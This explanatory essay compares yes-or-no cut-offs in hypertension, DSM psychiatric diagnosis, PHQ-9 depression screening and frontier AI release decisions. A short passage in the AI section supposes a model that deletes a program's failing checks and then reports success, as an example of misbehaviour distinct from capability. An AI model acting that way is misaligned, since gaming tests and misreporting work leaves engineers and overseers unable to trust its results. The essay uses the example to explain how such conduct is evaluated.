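# Yes-or-no verdicts in psychiatric diagnosis and in AI release decisions

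## Yes-or-no diagnoses, graded measurements and release decisions

A categorical verdict is a finding with only a few possible values, usually yes or no. Doctors, courts, insurers and regulators often have to give such verdicts about a dimension, a quantity that varies by degree. Diagnosing high blood pressure is a simple example. Two more complex examples are psychiatric diagnosis, which has long been disputed, and the decision whether to release a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, which is a recent one.

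A blood-pressure reading gives the systolic pressure, when the heart contracts, and the diastolic pressure, when it relaxes, both in millimetres of mercury. Each can take any value over a wide range. Doctors in Europe diagnose hypertension, or high blood pressure, once the systolic pressure reaches 140 or the diastolic reaches 90. If a patient's repeated readings rise from 139/89 to 140/90, the diagnosis changes from no hypertension to hypertension. The point at which the verdict changes is called the threshold, or cut-off. Europe's two specialist societies now write separate guidelines, but Zeniodi, Tsaganos and colleagues (2026), in *European Hypertension Guidelines*, found that both use the same threshold.

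The blood pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension has moved a good deal. Flacco, Minoia and colleagues (2026) traced it through 32 guidelines in *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time*. The World Health Organization (WHO) set it at 160/95 in 1978 and had lowered it to 140/90 by 1993. American cardiologists lowered it to 130/80 in 2017 and kept that threshold in their latest revision, under which 46.7% of American adults have high blood pressure (American College of Cardiology, *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment*, 2025). A person at 135/85 would therefore be diagnosed with hypertension (stage 1) in Boston but not in Athens.

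### Condition, measurement and decision

People arguing about yes-or-no cutoffs tend to confuse three questions: whether the underlying condition is a distinct category or a matter of degree, how people measure it, and what someone has to decide.

*The Pickering-Platt debate* (Pearce, 2025) recounts a dispute between two British physicians in the 1950s and 1960s over whether hypertension differs from normal blood pressure in kind or only in degree. Robert Platt held that hypertension was a distinct disease, perhaps caused by a single dominant gene. If he was right, the population would contain two groups, one whose blood pressure climbs in middle age and one whose pressure barely rises, and a plot of everyone's readings should show two humps. George Pickering expected one hump, with hypertension as only its upper end. He wrote that doctors could make the disease "as common or as rare as we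 wish" by moving the cutoff.

Platt and Pickering disagreed partly because they had studied different people. Platt worked from patients ill enough to be in hospital, who underrepresent the middle of the distribution, while Pickering used surveys of healthy communities. Later population studies found the single hump. Geneticists have also found more than 500 places in the genome that bear on blood pressure, each with a small effect, a pattern that a one-gene disease would not produce. Pickering did concede that the smooth curve could hide a few single-gene disorders, since a condition can be mostly a matter of degree and still include some distinct diseases.

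A graded measurement does not prove that the condition itself is graded. Pregnancy is very nearly a yes-or-no condition, yet the test for it detects a hormone whose concentration varies continuously. Kecmanovic (2012), in *The Gradation of Psychopathology*, criticizes scales that rate delusions from mild to severe. Such a scale can include both a person who is unsure of a strange idea and willing to hear other explanations, and a person who cannot imagine being wrong, though he thinks these two states differ in kind. He argues from clinical experience and offers no data, so this doesn't establish that delusions are a distinct kind. It does show why the existence of a scale is weak evidence that a condition is graded, since a scale can produce graded numbers for almost anything.

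Then there is the decision. A doctor with a patient in the room either prescribes a drug or doesn't. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had to say when doctors should start, and NICE's *Hypertension in adults* (2019) begins by granting that blood pressure has no natural cut-off. The line for treatment therefore has to come from a calculation of risk and benefit. In the trials that NICE reviewed, about four years of treatment prevented roughly 4 strokes per 1,000 people who started with a systolic pressure below 140, 6 per 1,000 who started between 140 and 159, and 19 per 1,000 who started at 160 or more. NICE rated this evidence low or very low in quality, and the first two figures are compatible with no benefit at all. Still, the benefit seems to grow with the starting pressure, and the figures alone cannot fix the point at which it outweighs the side effects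 and the cost. (Decision analysts call the probability above which acting is better than not acting the decision threshold.)

Guidelines can recommend drugs for a patient without hypertension and let a doctor delay them for a patient who has it. A patient at 135/85 does not have hypertension under the European Society of Cardiology's definition, but the society recommends drugs if the patient's chance of a heart attack, stroke or similar event over ten years is above 10% and three months of changes in diet and exercise have failed. A patient just over 140/90 and otherwise at low risk does have hypertension, but the European Society of Hypertension allows the doctor to hold off on drugs for three to six months. The gap between diagnosis and treatment was wider still in the first official American guideline, from 1977, which defined hypertension as a diastolic pressure of at least 90 and recommended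 drugs from 105.

A yes-or-no decision can be made about a condition that varies by degree, and evidence that a condition is graded does not show that anyone could do without a cutoff. As Kecmanovic points out, a psychiatrist who regards depression as a dimension still has to know how severe it must be before treatment is warranted.

### The psychiatric manuals

Psychiatry's best-known diagnostic cutoffs are in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. For each disorder it gives criteria, typically a list of symptoms of which the patient must have a certain number. The association began to print explicit criteria in 1980, partly because of a 1971 finding, recounted by Kecmanovic, that psychiatrists in New York diagnosed schizophrenia twice as often as psychiatrists in London who had interviewed the same patients.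 The current edition, DSM-5-TR, dates from 2022. Besides clinicians, its users include schools, courts and the insurance industry, according to the association's *What is the DSM?*. The manual contains no guidance on treatment, so clinicians must decide that separately after making a diagnosis.

The *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD) is WHO's list of all diseases, including mental ones. Its codes go into health records and onto death certificates, and the resulting data support statistics and payment systems, according to WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)*. In the United States, a clinician uses the DSM's criteria to reach a diagnosis and then writes an ICD code on the insurance claim because, as the American Psychiatric Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, the DSM has no codes of its own.

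The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) is a research system that describes patients by scores on many dimensions instead of by diagnoses. It is based on evidence that mental disorders have no sharp boundaries with health or with one another. Narrow symptoms and traits are at the bottom of the hierarchy, and near the top are broad groupings such as "internalising", which includes anxiety and low mood. A HiTOP profile carries more information than a DSM label, but clinicians who favour HiTOP still have to use DSM and ICD categories as well, because treatment guidelines and drug approvals refer to them.

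### What an AI developer decides before release

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train large general-purpose AI models, and people in the field call the most capable ones "frontier" models. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it, partly to learn whether it could help someone do serious damage, such as attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. The developer then decides whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the engineers' term "go/no-go decisions" for such choices, including whether to start a large training run.

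A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that says which findings about a model require which safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 framework matched specific abilities to specific safety measures. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the developer reduced them. Most thresholds so far have been capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might define one as the ability to give a person with basic scientific training real help towards making a biological weapon. The developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold, but must usually add protections first.

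Koessler and colleagues treat thresholds based on a model's capabilities, rather than on the harm it might cause, as a practical compromise. They consider risk thresholds more principled, since these state directly how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. Other industries use risk thresholds. British nuclear regulators, for example, regard a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, with a band in between, so a verdict can have three values. But Koessler and colleagues judged that estimates of risk from AI were still highly unreliable, and capabilities are easier to test. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

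NICE reasons about blood pressure in much the same way. Doctors can measure a patient's blood pressure, and an estimate of stroke risk helps NICE decide where to set the threshold. One of NICE's estimates drew on trials with nearly 193,000 participants, but nobody has run anything like that for biological weapons.

A deployment gate is a point in time when a model must get approval before people use it more widely, whereas a threshold is a position on a scale. A company might require approval before its own staff use a newly trained model, and again before the model goes from a small group of outside testers to the public. The same test result can be good enough to pass one gate but not the next.

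All of this concerns capability, or what a model can do. Misbehaviour, by contrast, is conduct that neither the developer nor the user authorised, such as deceiving people, cheating on a test or going beyond the permitted scope of a task. Suppose an engineer asks a model to repair a program that fails its automatic checks. The model's ability to find the fault is part of its capability, while deleting the checks and reporting success would be misbehaviour. A weak model may do this more or less often than a strong one.

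Capability and misbehaviour also call for different tests. Testers measure capability by pushing the model to do its best at a dangerous task. They measure misbehaviour by giving it ordinary work many times and counting how often it does something that nobody asked for. This rate depends heavily on which situations the testers thought to include. A developer may have to base a single release decision on two graded measurements, the model's level of ability and its rate of misbehaviour.

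### What a cut-off discards

Turning a score into a yes-or-no verdict discards information. For example, three people, or three models, might score 9, 10 and 25 on a test where 10 or more counts as positive. The cutoff separates the 9 from the 10, which are one point apart, but groups the 10 with the 25, which are fifteen points apart. Anyone who later sees only the word "positive" can't tell whether the score was 10 or 25.

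Yes-or-no verdicts also obscure change over time. If the cutoff is 10, a patient whose score falls from 25 to 10 is still positive, while a patient whose score falls from 10 to 9 no longer is. A clinic that counted only verdicts would record the one-point improvement as a success and the fifteen-point improvement as a failure.

Measurement error also makes verdicts near the cutoff unreliable. If a repeat test can shift a score by two points either way, a 9 or a 10 might fall on the other side of the cutoff next week, whereas a 25 will stay positive. The grey zone is the range of scores where error leaves the verdict unsettled, here 8 to 11.

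This does not make the cut-off a mistake. If the only choice is whether to treat, it may be right to make the same decision for a score of 10 as for a score of 25. The lost detail starts to matter when the verdict reaches someone who has a different decision to make and needs the score itself.

### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to a diagnosis and to a release decision. For hypertension in Europe the answers are fairly clear.

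1. What was measured? Pressure in the upper arm, after at least five minutes of sitting, in three readings a minute or two apart.
2. Who needed the verdict? Chiefly the doctor and the patient, who had to settle whether to start drugs.
3. Where was the line? At 140/90, because trials show a benefit from treatment above that level. American cardiologists put it at 130/80.
4. What happened near it? Doctors measure again. The European Society of Hypertension wants high readings confirmed on at least two visits unless the case is severe, and the European Society of Cardiology prefers confirmation outside the clinic. Some people's pressure rises only in front of a doctor ("white-coat" hypertension), and other people's is normal only there.
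5. What was lost? The distance from the line, since 141/91 and 190/110 both count as hypertension, and everything else that bears on the patient's risk. Zeniodi and colleagues warn that people at high risk whose readings are normal or only slightly raised would get too little treatment from a doctor who looked at blood pressure alone.

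## The DSM: evidence of degree and the decision to keep categories

Pickering and Platt could argue over a plot of blood-pressure readings. Psychiatrists have no such measurement for depression or schizophrenia, only answers to questions about symptoms, and the shape of a plot of those answers depends partly on which questions the researcher picked. Psychologists who wanted to know whether disorders are distinct categories therefore needed a better test than counting the peaks in a plot.

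### Taxometric analysis

The American psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric analysis to test his conjecture that vulnerability to schizophrenia is something a person either has or lacks. Researchers now use the method to look for hidden categories behind many kinds of symptoms and traits.

In one version, a researcher measures hopelessness and poor sleep in a thousand people. She lines them up from the best sleepers to the worst, cuts the line near one end, and calculates how much more hopeless the worse sleepers are, on average, than the better sleepers. She repeats the calculation as she moves the cut along the line. The difference peaks where the cut best separates two distinct groups, if the sample contains them, but there is no such peak if people differ only by degree.

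Curves from real data are messy, and researchers used to judge them by eye. Nearly all studies since 2010 compare the real curve with curves from two sets of simulated data, one built with a hidden category and one built from a continuum. They calculate an index between 0 and 1 by dividing the real curve's distance from the continuum curve by the sum of its distances from both. At 0.5, the two models fit equally well. Researchers read a value above 0.55 as evidence of a category, a value below 0.45 as evidence of a continuum, and anything in between as ambiguous.

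Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, pooled 317 findings that used this index. Of these, 240 favoured a dimension, 53 favoured a category and 24 were ambiguous. The index averaged 0.42 for mental disorders and 0.36 for normal variation, such as personality traits, a difference that chance could explain. So the researchers found no good evidence that disorders are more category-like than ordinary differences between people.

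The results are firmest for mood, anxiety and personality disorders. For eating disorders, substance use and childhood disorders the average was close to 0.5, which leaves the question open.

Older studies had found many more categories. Of the findings made without the simulated comparison, 58% favoured a category, compared with 17% of those made with it. The contrast is starkest for schizotypy, the proneness to odd beliefs and perceptions that first interested Meehl: 29 of 33 findings made without the index supported a category, but only 1 of 11 made with it did. Since simulations show that the index is not biased either way, Haslam and colleagues conclude that many of the early categories were spurious.

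Most disorders are rare, so a sample may contain too few patients to show up as a group, and the newer method could therefore miss real categories. Haslam and colleagues checked this by comparing community samples with clinical ones, where patients are much more common. The averages were almost the same (0.410 and 0.401).

They did find six psychological candidates for real categories: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of rage), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. The standard of evidence was low, however. For most of these, a second research group had repeated the finding only once, and for paedophilia, four findings supported a category and three did not.

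Autism is the most widely studied of the six, and the evidence that it is a category now looks weaker. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, reviewed 14 taxometric studies of developmental conditions. Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and language impairment appeared continuous. Four studies had tested whether autism as a whole is a category, and all four mostly found that it is. But all four had, or probably had, merged people from separate sources in at least part of their data, such as patients from a clinic and volunteers from outside it. A merged sample has too few people in the middle of the range, much as Platt's hospital sample did. When Toffalini and colleagues simulated continuous data and sampled it this way, the analysis consistently produced a category that wasn't there.

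How much this distorts real studies is less clear, since Haslam and colleagues had found little difference between mixed and unmixed samples in the wider literature. Autism, though mostly graded, could also include a real distinct group, because a small share of autistic people carry rare genetic variants with large effects. Pickering allowed for the same possibility in hypertension.

Most of this work concerns the line between having a disorder and not having it, but the lines between disorders are blurred too. According to *Alternative DSM-5 Model for Personality Disorders*, part of the manual, the typical patient who meets the criteria for one personality disorder frequently also meets the criteria for others.

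### Scores against yes-or-no diagnoses

Other research compares how well yes-or-no categories and continuous scores work as measures, whatever the underlying condition is like. *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology* (Markon, Chmielewski and Miller, 2011) combined 58 studies with 59,575 participants. Using a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no category raised reliability (how consistent a measure is) by about 15% and validity (how well it captures what it is supposed to capture) by about 37%, with few exceptions across disorders or types of sample.

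The gain in validity means that a researcher who keeps the scores needs little more than half as many participants. The number a study needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the correlation it is trying to detect, and 1/1.37² is about 0.53.

The finding gives clinicians a strong reason to record the score but a weaker reason to drop the cut-off, because a clinic can keep both.

### How often two clinicians agree

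The American Psychiatric Association tested the reliability of DSM-5 diagnoses while preparing the manual. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports the results from eleven academic centres. Two clinicians, assigned at random, interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, each unaware of any earlier diagnosis. They interviewed as they normally would and then went through a computerised checklist of the criteria. The researchers included patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms, whom earlier trials had often excluded, so they expected lower agreement.

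They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows some of the results for adults.

| Diagnosis | Kappa at each site | Pooled kappa | Label in the trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.78 | very good |
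| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.63, 0.69 | 0.67 | very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.56 | good |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.75, 0.34 | 0.54 | good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.50, 0.39 | 0.46 | good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.42, 0.27, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.28 | questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | 0.19, −0.04 | 0.00 | unacceptable |

The kappa of 0.28 for major depression is striking because the diagnosis is so common. To see what it means, suppose that two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. By chance alone they would agree about 58 patients (9 whom both diagnose and 49 whom neither does). If they agree about 70, kappa is (70 − 58)/(100 − 58), or about 0.29, and the second clinician confirms only 15 of the first clinician's 30 diagnoses. With a kappa of 0.67, the figure for PTSD, the second clinician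 would confirm about 23.

The labels in the last column are cut-offs on a graded measure. A kappa of 0.40 counts as "good", but the schizophrenia result from San Antonio was 0.39 and so counts as "questionable". Some psychiatrists thought the bands too generous. The letter *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, written before the results were out, cited a study of children's skin lesions that had described a reliability of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor".

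*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, the editorial that accompanied the results, attributes depression's poor showing to the breadth of its criteria, which cover both gravely disabled patients and many people who never seek treatment. Depression also often occurs with anxiety, and the attempt to make that mixture a separate diagnosis produced the zero at the bottom of the table. The editorial adds that the trials allowed one interview per clinician, whereas in ordinary practice a clinician can see how the illness develops and reconsider the diagnosis.

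Graded measures of depression appeared more reliable. When adult patients in the same trials rated their own symptoms twice, agreement on both depression scales was above 0.6. *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced* describes a similar exercise in which parents rated nine depressive symptoms in 288 children, each from 0 to 3, and rated them again one to two weeks later. The agreement between the two totals was 0.83. Neither figure is directly comparable with 0.28, because one person answering the same questions twice tends to agree with herself more than two clinicians agree with each other. Markon and colleagues' 15% is a better guide to the effect of changing the scale.

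Poor agreement between clinicians also does not show that a condition is graded. Haslam and colleagues grouped PTSD with the anxiety disorders, where the findings consistently favour a dimension, yet clinicians in the field trials agreed fairly well on PTSD diagnoses. A diagnosis can be reliable without marking a natural boundary if its criteria are clear enough.

### The personality-disorder vote of 2012

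Personality disorders were the obvious place for the DSM to try dimensions, because the evidence for a continuum is especially strong there and the existing diagnoses notoriously overlap. The work group for these disorders drew up a hybrid model. A clinician would rate the impairment in a patient's sense of self and relationships and identify the patient's troublesome traits, but could still diagnose a specific disorder.

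The chairs of the DSM-5 work groups approved the model unanimously, but several of the association's review committees thought the evidence for the model and its clinical usefulness was too weak. The trustees sided with the reviewers. They approved final criteria that kept the old personality categories almost unchanged in the main text, and they put the hybrid model in Section III, the part for "emerging measures and models". The American Psychiatric Association (2012) announced the approval on 1 December of that year. According to DSM-5, the trustees made these choices to preserve continuity with current clinical practice.

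*Personality disorder in DSM-5*, an oral history of the episode by Zachar, Krueger and Kendler, describes a clash over what counts as validation and how much evidence a large change needs. Participants also disagreed about whether clinicians would find the hybrid useful, and outside experts on personality disorder were divided. The field-trial editorial mentions "severe reservations" among experienced clinicians.

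The standard of proof was arguably lopsided. The reviewers asked for evidence that the proposed replacement was valid and useful, while the existing categories stayed by default. There is a case for this when many people already rely on a system and switching would be disruptive, but it makes the vote poor evidence that the categories were better.

WHO has since moved to a mainly dimensional model of personality disorder in ICD-11. In 2024, a proposal to replace the ten categories in the DSM with a single, graded disorder entered its review process. *Psychiatric News*, the association's newspaper, reported a session on the proposal at which John Oldham, who had co-chaired the original work group, discussed the 2012 defeat.

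### The 2026 roadmap

In 2024 the American Psychiatric Association set up a Future DSM Strategic Committee under the psychiatrist Maria Oquendo. The committee published five papers in January 2026, which the association summarises in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). The papers are proposals, and at the launch the association could not give a release date, according to Psychiatric Times (2026).

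The committee accepted much of the case against categories, agreeing that many patients' symptoms lie along a spectrum of severity and that some symptoms, such as anxiety, occur across many disorders. It still kept the diagnoses. Aftab (2026), in *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM*, quotes its reason: "Clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options."

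Its second reason was the lack of a replacement. In *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*, Oquendo and colleagues (2026) accept as valid the concern that DSM disorders do not follow natural divisions, but they conclude that no solution is ready to adopt and that clinicians need something to work with in the meantime. They are also wary of the side effects of changing the manual. When DSM-5 dropped Rett syndrome, a developmental disorder, because researchers had found its genetic cause, some American payers stopped covering treatment of its psychiatric symptoms.

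Under the proposal a clinician would record four kinds of information, which the committee calls domains:

1. Context: income, housing, culture, upbringing, other illnesses, how well the patient functions and how the patient rates his or her quality of life.
2. Biology: results from brain scans, genetics, blood tests and the like, once researchers have validated any. Outside Alzheimer's disease no such test is yet good enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis.
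3. Diagnoses, each with a rating of severity. The clinician can stop at a broad heading such as "psychosis" when information is short, or go on to a specific disorder.
4. Symptoms that cut across diagnoses, such as anxiety or trouble concentrating, even when they don't amount to a disorder of their own.

The committee's example is a patient with prolonged grief disorder, PTSD and alcohol use disorder. Today the record might list little more than those three diagnoses. In the new format it would also show that the patient is poor, may lose a job, suffered physical abuse as a child and has irritable bowel syndrome. A brain scan finding would go under biology. The record would also include a severity rating for each diagnosis and a separate note of anxiety, which is not specific to any of them.

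The third domain still contains yes-or-no verdicts, since someone has to decide whether the patient has PTSD, but less information is lost afterwards. A severity rating records the difference between a patient who barely qualifies for a diagnosis and one who is very ill, and the fourth domain records symptoms that fall short of a diagnosis and would otherwise be left out. The broad headings also let a clinician classify a patient who is plainly unwell but fits no specific disorder.

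DSM-5 already included measures of cross-cutting symptoms, but they were in Section III, next to the rejected personality model, and the committee says that readers often took them to be optional. The new plan makes them part of the ordinary record, though busy clinicians may not fill them in. The subcommittee on functioning recommends short questionnaires, of 12 and 16 items, and admits that even these may be infeasible in many settings.

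### Arguments for the category, and replies

The most familiar defence of categories is that they are convenient in everyday work. A clinician can convey a good deal to a colleague with the word "schizophrenia", whereas a profile of scores on a dozen dimensions takes longer to describe. Even critics such as Aftab, a psychiatrist in Cleveland, accept this, and he calls the DSM a "good enough" shared language. But a diagnosis communicates well only if both clinicians would apply it to the same patient, and the field trials suggest that for major depression they often wouldn't.

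Speed matters even more in emergency work. A doctor who meets a frightened patient hearing voices has to decide within minutes whether to admit, treat or send them home, and cannot start with a long questionnaire. This is a good argument for quick categories, though not necessarily for the DSM's. A broad heading such as "psychosis" may be all the doctor needs at first, and she could stop there under the roadmap.

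Defenders also say that categories help doctors rule out medical causes. An underactive thyroid can cause low mood and exhaustion, and an infection or a drug can cause hallucinations. Working through a list of possible diagnoses prompts a doctor to check for these, whereas a high score on a depression scale doesn't indicate what caused the symptoms. The point is fair, but the categories that matter most here are thyroid disease and infection, and a doctor can test for both whether she records the patient's mood as a diagnosis or as a score.

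A more theoretical argument is that people can pass abruptly from well to ill even when the scale is continuous. Water, for example, freezes at a particular point although temperature varies smoothly. Depression might work similarly if poor sleep leads to exhaustion, exhaustion leads to worry, and worry makes sleep worse. A person under growing strain could stay fairly well for months and then slide within days into a state that sustains itself.

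Taxometric studies don't refute this argument, because most of them compare many people at one moment and the argument is about how one person changes over time. If people reach a tipping point at different levels of strain and end up with different levels of symptoms, the population could look like a smooth continuum even though each person worsened suddenly. But if tipping points differ, the argument doesn't support a single cut-off for everyone. It would favour watching each patient for signs of sudden worsening, which requires scoring symptoms repeatedly.

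The remaining reason for keeping categories is the committee's own, that clinical decisions are choices among a limited set of options. That is true, but a clinician makes several such decisions about the same patient, such as whether to offer therapy, prescribe a drug or admit them to hospital. Each decision has its own benefits and harms, and therefore its own threshold, so one diagnostic line can't be in the right place for all of them. The committee's premise supports having cut-offs, probably more than one per disorder, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis must supply them.

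Aftab makes a related complaint. He writes that doctors chose the threshold for hypertension to manage the risk of heart disease and stroke, whereas the DSM's thresholds "do not seem to clearly optimize anything". Some, such as the five-symptom rule for depression, are best guesses. Others reflect public relations. The manual requires twelve months of symptoms for prolonged grief disorder, reportedly longer than the research supported, because its makers feared a backlash. Aftab doesn't object to provisional thresholds, but he wants the manual to disclose the evidence behind each one and whether a different threshold would better serve a different clinical purpose. This seems the easiest of all the proposals to adopt, since it needs no new measurements and leaves every diagnosis in place.

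Other critics think the roadmap avoids the main problem. *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026), a commentary in Psychiatric Times, argues that the committee added context and biology around the diagnoses while largely overlooking whether the diagnoses are valid. The committee answers that there is nothing better to adopt yet, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks HiTOP is already better.

### Is HiTOP more useful in the clinic?

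HiTOP aims for dimensions in a stricter sense than the roadmap does. Drawing on work by the psychologist Christopher Hopwood and colleagues, Aftab separates three senses of the word. In the loosest, a dimension is any quantity that can be added up, such as the number of depressive symptoms. In a stricter sense, the symptoms must vary together closely enough for a single underlying factor to account for them. In the strictest, that factor must also be distinguishable from its neighbours, as distress is from fear in HiTOP. The roadmap's severity ratings are dimensions only in the loosest sense, because they grade the existing disorders without settling whether those disorders are the right things to grade.

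According to Aftab's summary of the research, HiTOP's broad groupings give more stable results than DSM categories, have a cleaner statistical structure and are more strongly linked to outside evidence. These measurement advantages make it plausible that a clinician with a HiTOP profile would choose treatments better, but they don't demonstrate it. That would require comparing the decisions clinicians make with each system, and preferably how their patients fare.

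The same gap contributed to the rejection of the personality model in 2012, when reviewers wanted proof of clinical usefulness for a system that few clinicians had yet used. Researchers can hardly gather that proof while a new system stays out of ordinary practice. Aftab suggests printing HiTOP in the DSM's appendix as a bridge between the two approaches. That would make it official, but according to the committee, readers took the last set of dimensional measures printed there to be optional.

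## Depression: turning a severity score into a treatment decision

In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians assessing the same patient often disagreed about whether the patient had major depression. Doctors still have to decide whom to treat, usually based on a symptom count, a questionnaire score or both.

### Five symptoms out of nine

The DSM lists nine symptoms of major depression: low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a marked change in appetite or weight, sleeping too little or too much, visible restlessness or slowness, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of death or suicide. A diagnosis requires at least five during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with work, relationships or another important part of life, and the clinician must rule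 out causes such as drugs or a physical illness.

A patient with four disabling symptoms therefore does not qualify for the diagnosis. Two patients who do qualify may share only one symptom. *Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection* (Argyriou, Prestigiacomo and colleagues, 2025) cites a sample of 1,500 patients who met the symptom criteria in 170 different ways.

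The rule of five goes back to the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the 1980 edition. In *Dr. Robert Spitzer*, the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat recalls asking him about it in 2007. Spitzer said that his committee had asked clinicians and researchers how many symptoms a patient ought to have before they would diagnose depression, and had come up with "the arbitrary number of five". Carlat asked why they hadn't chosen four or six. "Because four just seemed like not enough," Spitzer said. "And six seemed like too much." He added that even with field trials, there was no sharp dividing line.

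The shared judgement of experienced clinicians has some value, but Spitzer asked them when they would give the diagnosis, not when they would start a particular treatment.

### The PHQ-9 and its cut-off of 10

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) turns the same nine symptoms into a score. The patient rates how often each one has been a problem over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Doctors usually count 10 or more as a positive screen, which is a reason to interview the patient but not yet a diagnosis. The cutoff and the diagnostic criteria can give different results. Someone with four symptoms nearly every day and no others scores 12, a positive screen, but has one symptom too few for major depression.

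*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled the individual records of 44,503 people from 100 studies. Everyone had a diagnostic interview within two weeks of filling in the questionnaire. In the 47 studies whose interviews came closest to ordinary clinical practice, a cut-off score of 10 had a sensitivity of 85% (the share of depressed people who screened positive) and a specificity of 85% (the share of people without depression who screened negative).

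Even with these figures, most patients who screen positive may not be depressed. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are depressed, about the proportion in the pooled data. Of those 100, 85 would screen positive, but so would 135 of the other 900, so only 39% of those who screen positive would be depressed. Negeri and colleagues estimate that this share would be 23% where one person in twenty is depressed and 65% where one in four is.

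The sensitivity also depends on which diagnostic interview the questionnaire is compared with. It fell to 64% in studies where lay interviewers followed a fixed script, although the specificity hardly changed. Negeri and colleagues think the scripted interviews diagnose many people who are not depressed, so when the questionnaire doesn't flag these people, it appears to have missed cases.

Sensitivity and specificity add up to more at a cut-off of 10 than at any other score. Negeri and colleagues used 10 as a reference point for that reason, but they see no clinical reason to prefer it. Adding the two percentages involves a value judgement. In the group of 1,000, one percentage point of sensitivity is one depressed person and one point of specificity is nine people without depression, so maximising the sum means treating one missed case as exactly as bad as nine false alarms. That may be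 about right for some purposes, but it is unlikely to be right for all of them.

Trials could in principle settle where the cut-off should be, by screening people with different cut-offs and comparing their outcomes. Negeri and colleagues knew of only one trial that had randomly assigned people to be screened or not screened with the PHQ-9 or its eight-item version. Its participants had recently had serious heart trouble, and only 7% of them scored 10 or more. The trial found no benefit from screening, but it provided little evidence about the cut-off because each treatment group had fewer than 40 patients who screened positive.

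### Pauker and Kassirer's decision threshold

Without such trials, a doctor can still work out a cut-off from the consequences of treating and not treating. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a simple method in 1975. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and *C* the harm of treating someone who doesn't, in the same units.

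Treatment brings a gain of *B* with probability *p* and a loss of *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average, compared with doing nothing, the patient gains

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

The doctor should treat if this is above zero, which means that *pB* must exceed *C* − *pC*. Moving the last term across gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and so

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) uses the equivalent form 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), with *H* for harm. This form shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm.

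Suppose, with invented numbers, that guided self-help (a workbook with occasional support from a practitioner) gives a depressed person a benefit of 20 points and anyone else a loss of 1 point in wasted time. A drug with unpleasant and sometimes dangerous side effects also gives a depressed person a benefit of 20 points, but gives anyone else a loss of 10. The threshold, meaning the chance of depression above which a treatment helps on average, is 1/21, or about 5%, for self-help and 10/30, or about 33%, for the drug. A patient with a 20% chance of being depressed should therefore get the workbook (an average gain of 3.2 points) but not the drug (an average loss of 4).

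The same numbers determine the PHQ-9 cut-off for each treatment. The table uses Negeri and colleagues' accuracy figures and the same group of 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed. It assumes that a clinic treats everyone who reaches the cut-off without interviewing them first.

| PHQ-9 cut-off | Depressed people treated | Other people treated | Net gain from self-help (points) | Net gain from the drug (points) |
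| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 98 | 423 | 1,537 | −2,270 |
| 7 | 95 | 288 | 1,612 | −980 |
| 10 | 85 | 135 | 1,565 | 350 |
| 13 | 67 | 63 | 1,277 | 710 |
| 15 | 52 | 36 | 1,004 | 680 |

Self-help does best with a cut-off of 7 and the drug with a cut-off of 13, though neighbouring scores do almost as well. If the clinic used 7 for both, the drug would do more harm than good. A compromise of 10 would lose very little of the gain from self-help but about half the gain from the drug. The clinic would have the same problem if it used a single diagnostic cut-off for both treatments.

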